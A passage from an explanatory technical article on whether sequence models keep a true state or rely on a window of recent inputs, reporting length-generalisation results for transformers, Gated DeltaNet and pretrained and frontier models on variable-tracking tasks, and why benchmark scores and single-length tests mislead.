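| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | generalises perfectly | fails just beyond the training length |
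| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | generalises perfectly | holds to about 10 times the training length |

Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like their recurrent part.

The two easiest levels are a poor test of whether a model has a state, because the answer is the latest value written to each variable. If the assignments are spread evenly over 16 variables, the latest write to each is usually among the last hundred or so. A window of a few hundred assignments would be enough to answer most of these questions at any length, so the transformers' decline must have another cause. The two harder levels need a long memory. At most 64 assignments write a fresh value, and the rest depend on existing values, so in the longest problems the answer usually depends on updates thousands of steps back.

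Pretrained models did worse than the models trained on the task. In whichever of the six formats suited them best, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B did well on values that never change and reached about 90 percent on overwriting, but scored at chance on swaps at every length. Models did much better when the problem looked like the long-text benchmark RULER than when it described spreadsheet cells.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all released in September 2026, were also tested. These models had to write out the final values themselves. They did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones they did no better than guessing once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

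One way to check whether real programs pose such problems is to count the steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. The median share of such steps was 0.08 at the two easier levels and about 0.75 at the harder ones. Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, cluster at very low and very high shares, so some real code resembles the levels on which the frontier models failed.

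### Why ordinary scores rarely show the difference

Standard benchmarks seldom contain inputs that distinguish a network that uses a window from one that uses a state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no history, so its window has length zero. The state affects which moves are legal only when a column fills up, and on a board with 1,000 rows, more than 99 percent of positions have no full column. Every move the model proposes in those positions is legal.

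Average loss hides the difference for the same reason, as it did for the even process. Many benchmark questions also fit entirely inside the model's window, where a function of the window can do anything that a state can, so even a perfect score on them doesn't show which one the network uses. In a test by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two incomplete clue lists left the same arrangements possible, it scored only 0.21 for treating them alike.

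### Two inferences that fail

Success at one length does not prove that a network computes a recursive function. A network that is right on every string of up to 500 symbols could be computing a function of only the last 500 inputs. It could also have a state that fails later, like the 16-bit counter that sticks at 2,048. The rotating model gets nearly every random string of length 720 right and nearly every one of length 300 wrong, so testing at one long length does not replace testing at many lengths.

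A network's failure after training does not prove that its architecture cannot represent the function. Whether van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks learned the rule depended on their starting weights and the amount of data. In tests by Tiňo and colleagues, Elman networks with four or eight units did not consistently match the variable-order Markov models, but those with 16 did.

Only a proof can show that no setting of the weights works, and the proof holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. The theorem about parity and non-negative eigenvalues is limited in this way.
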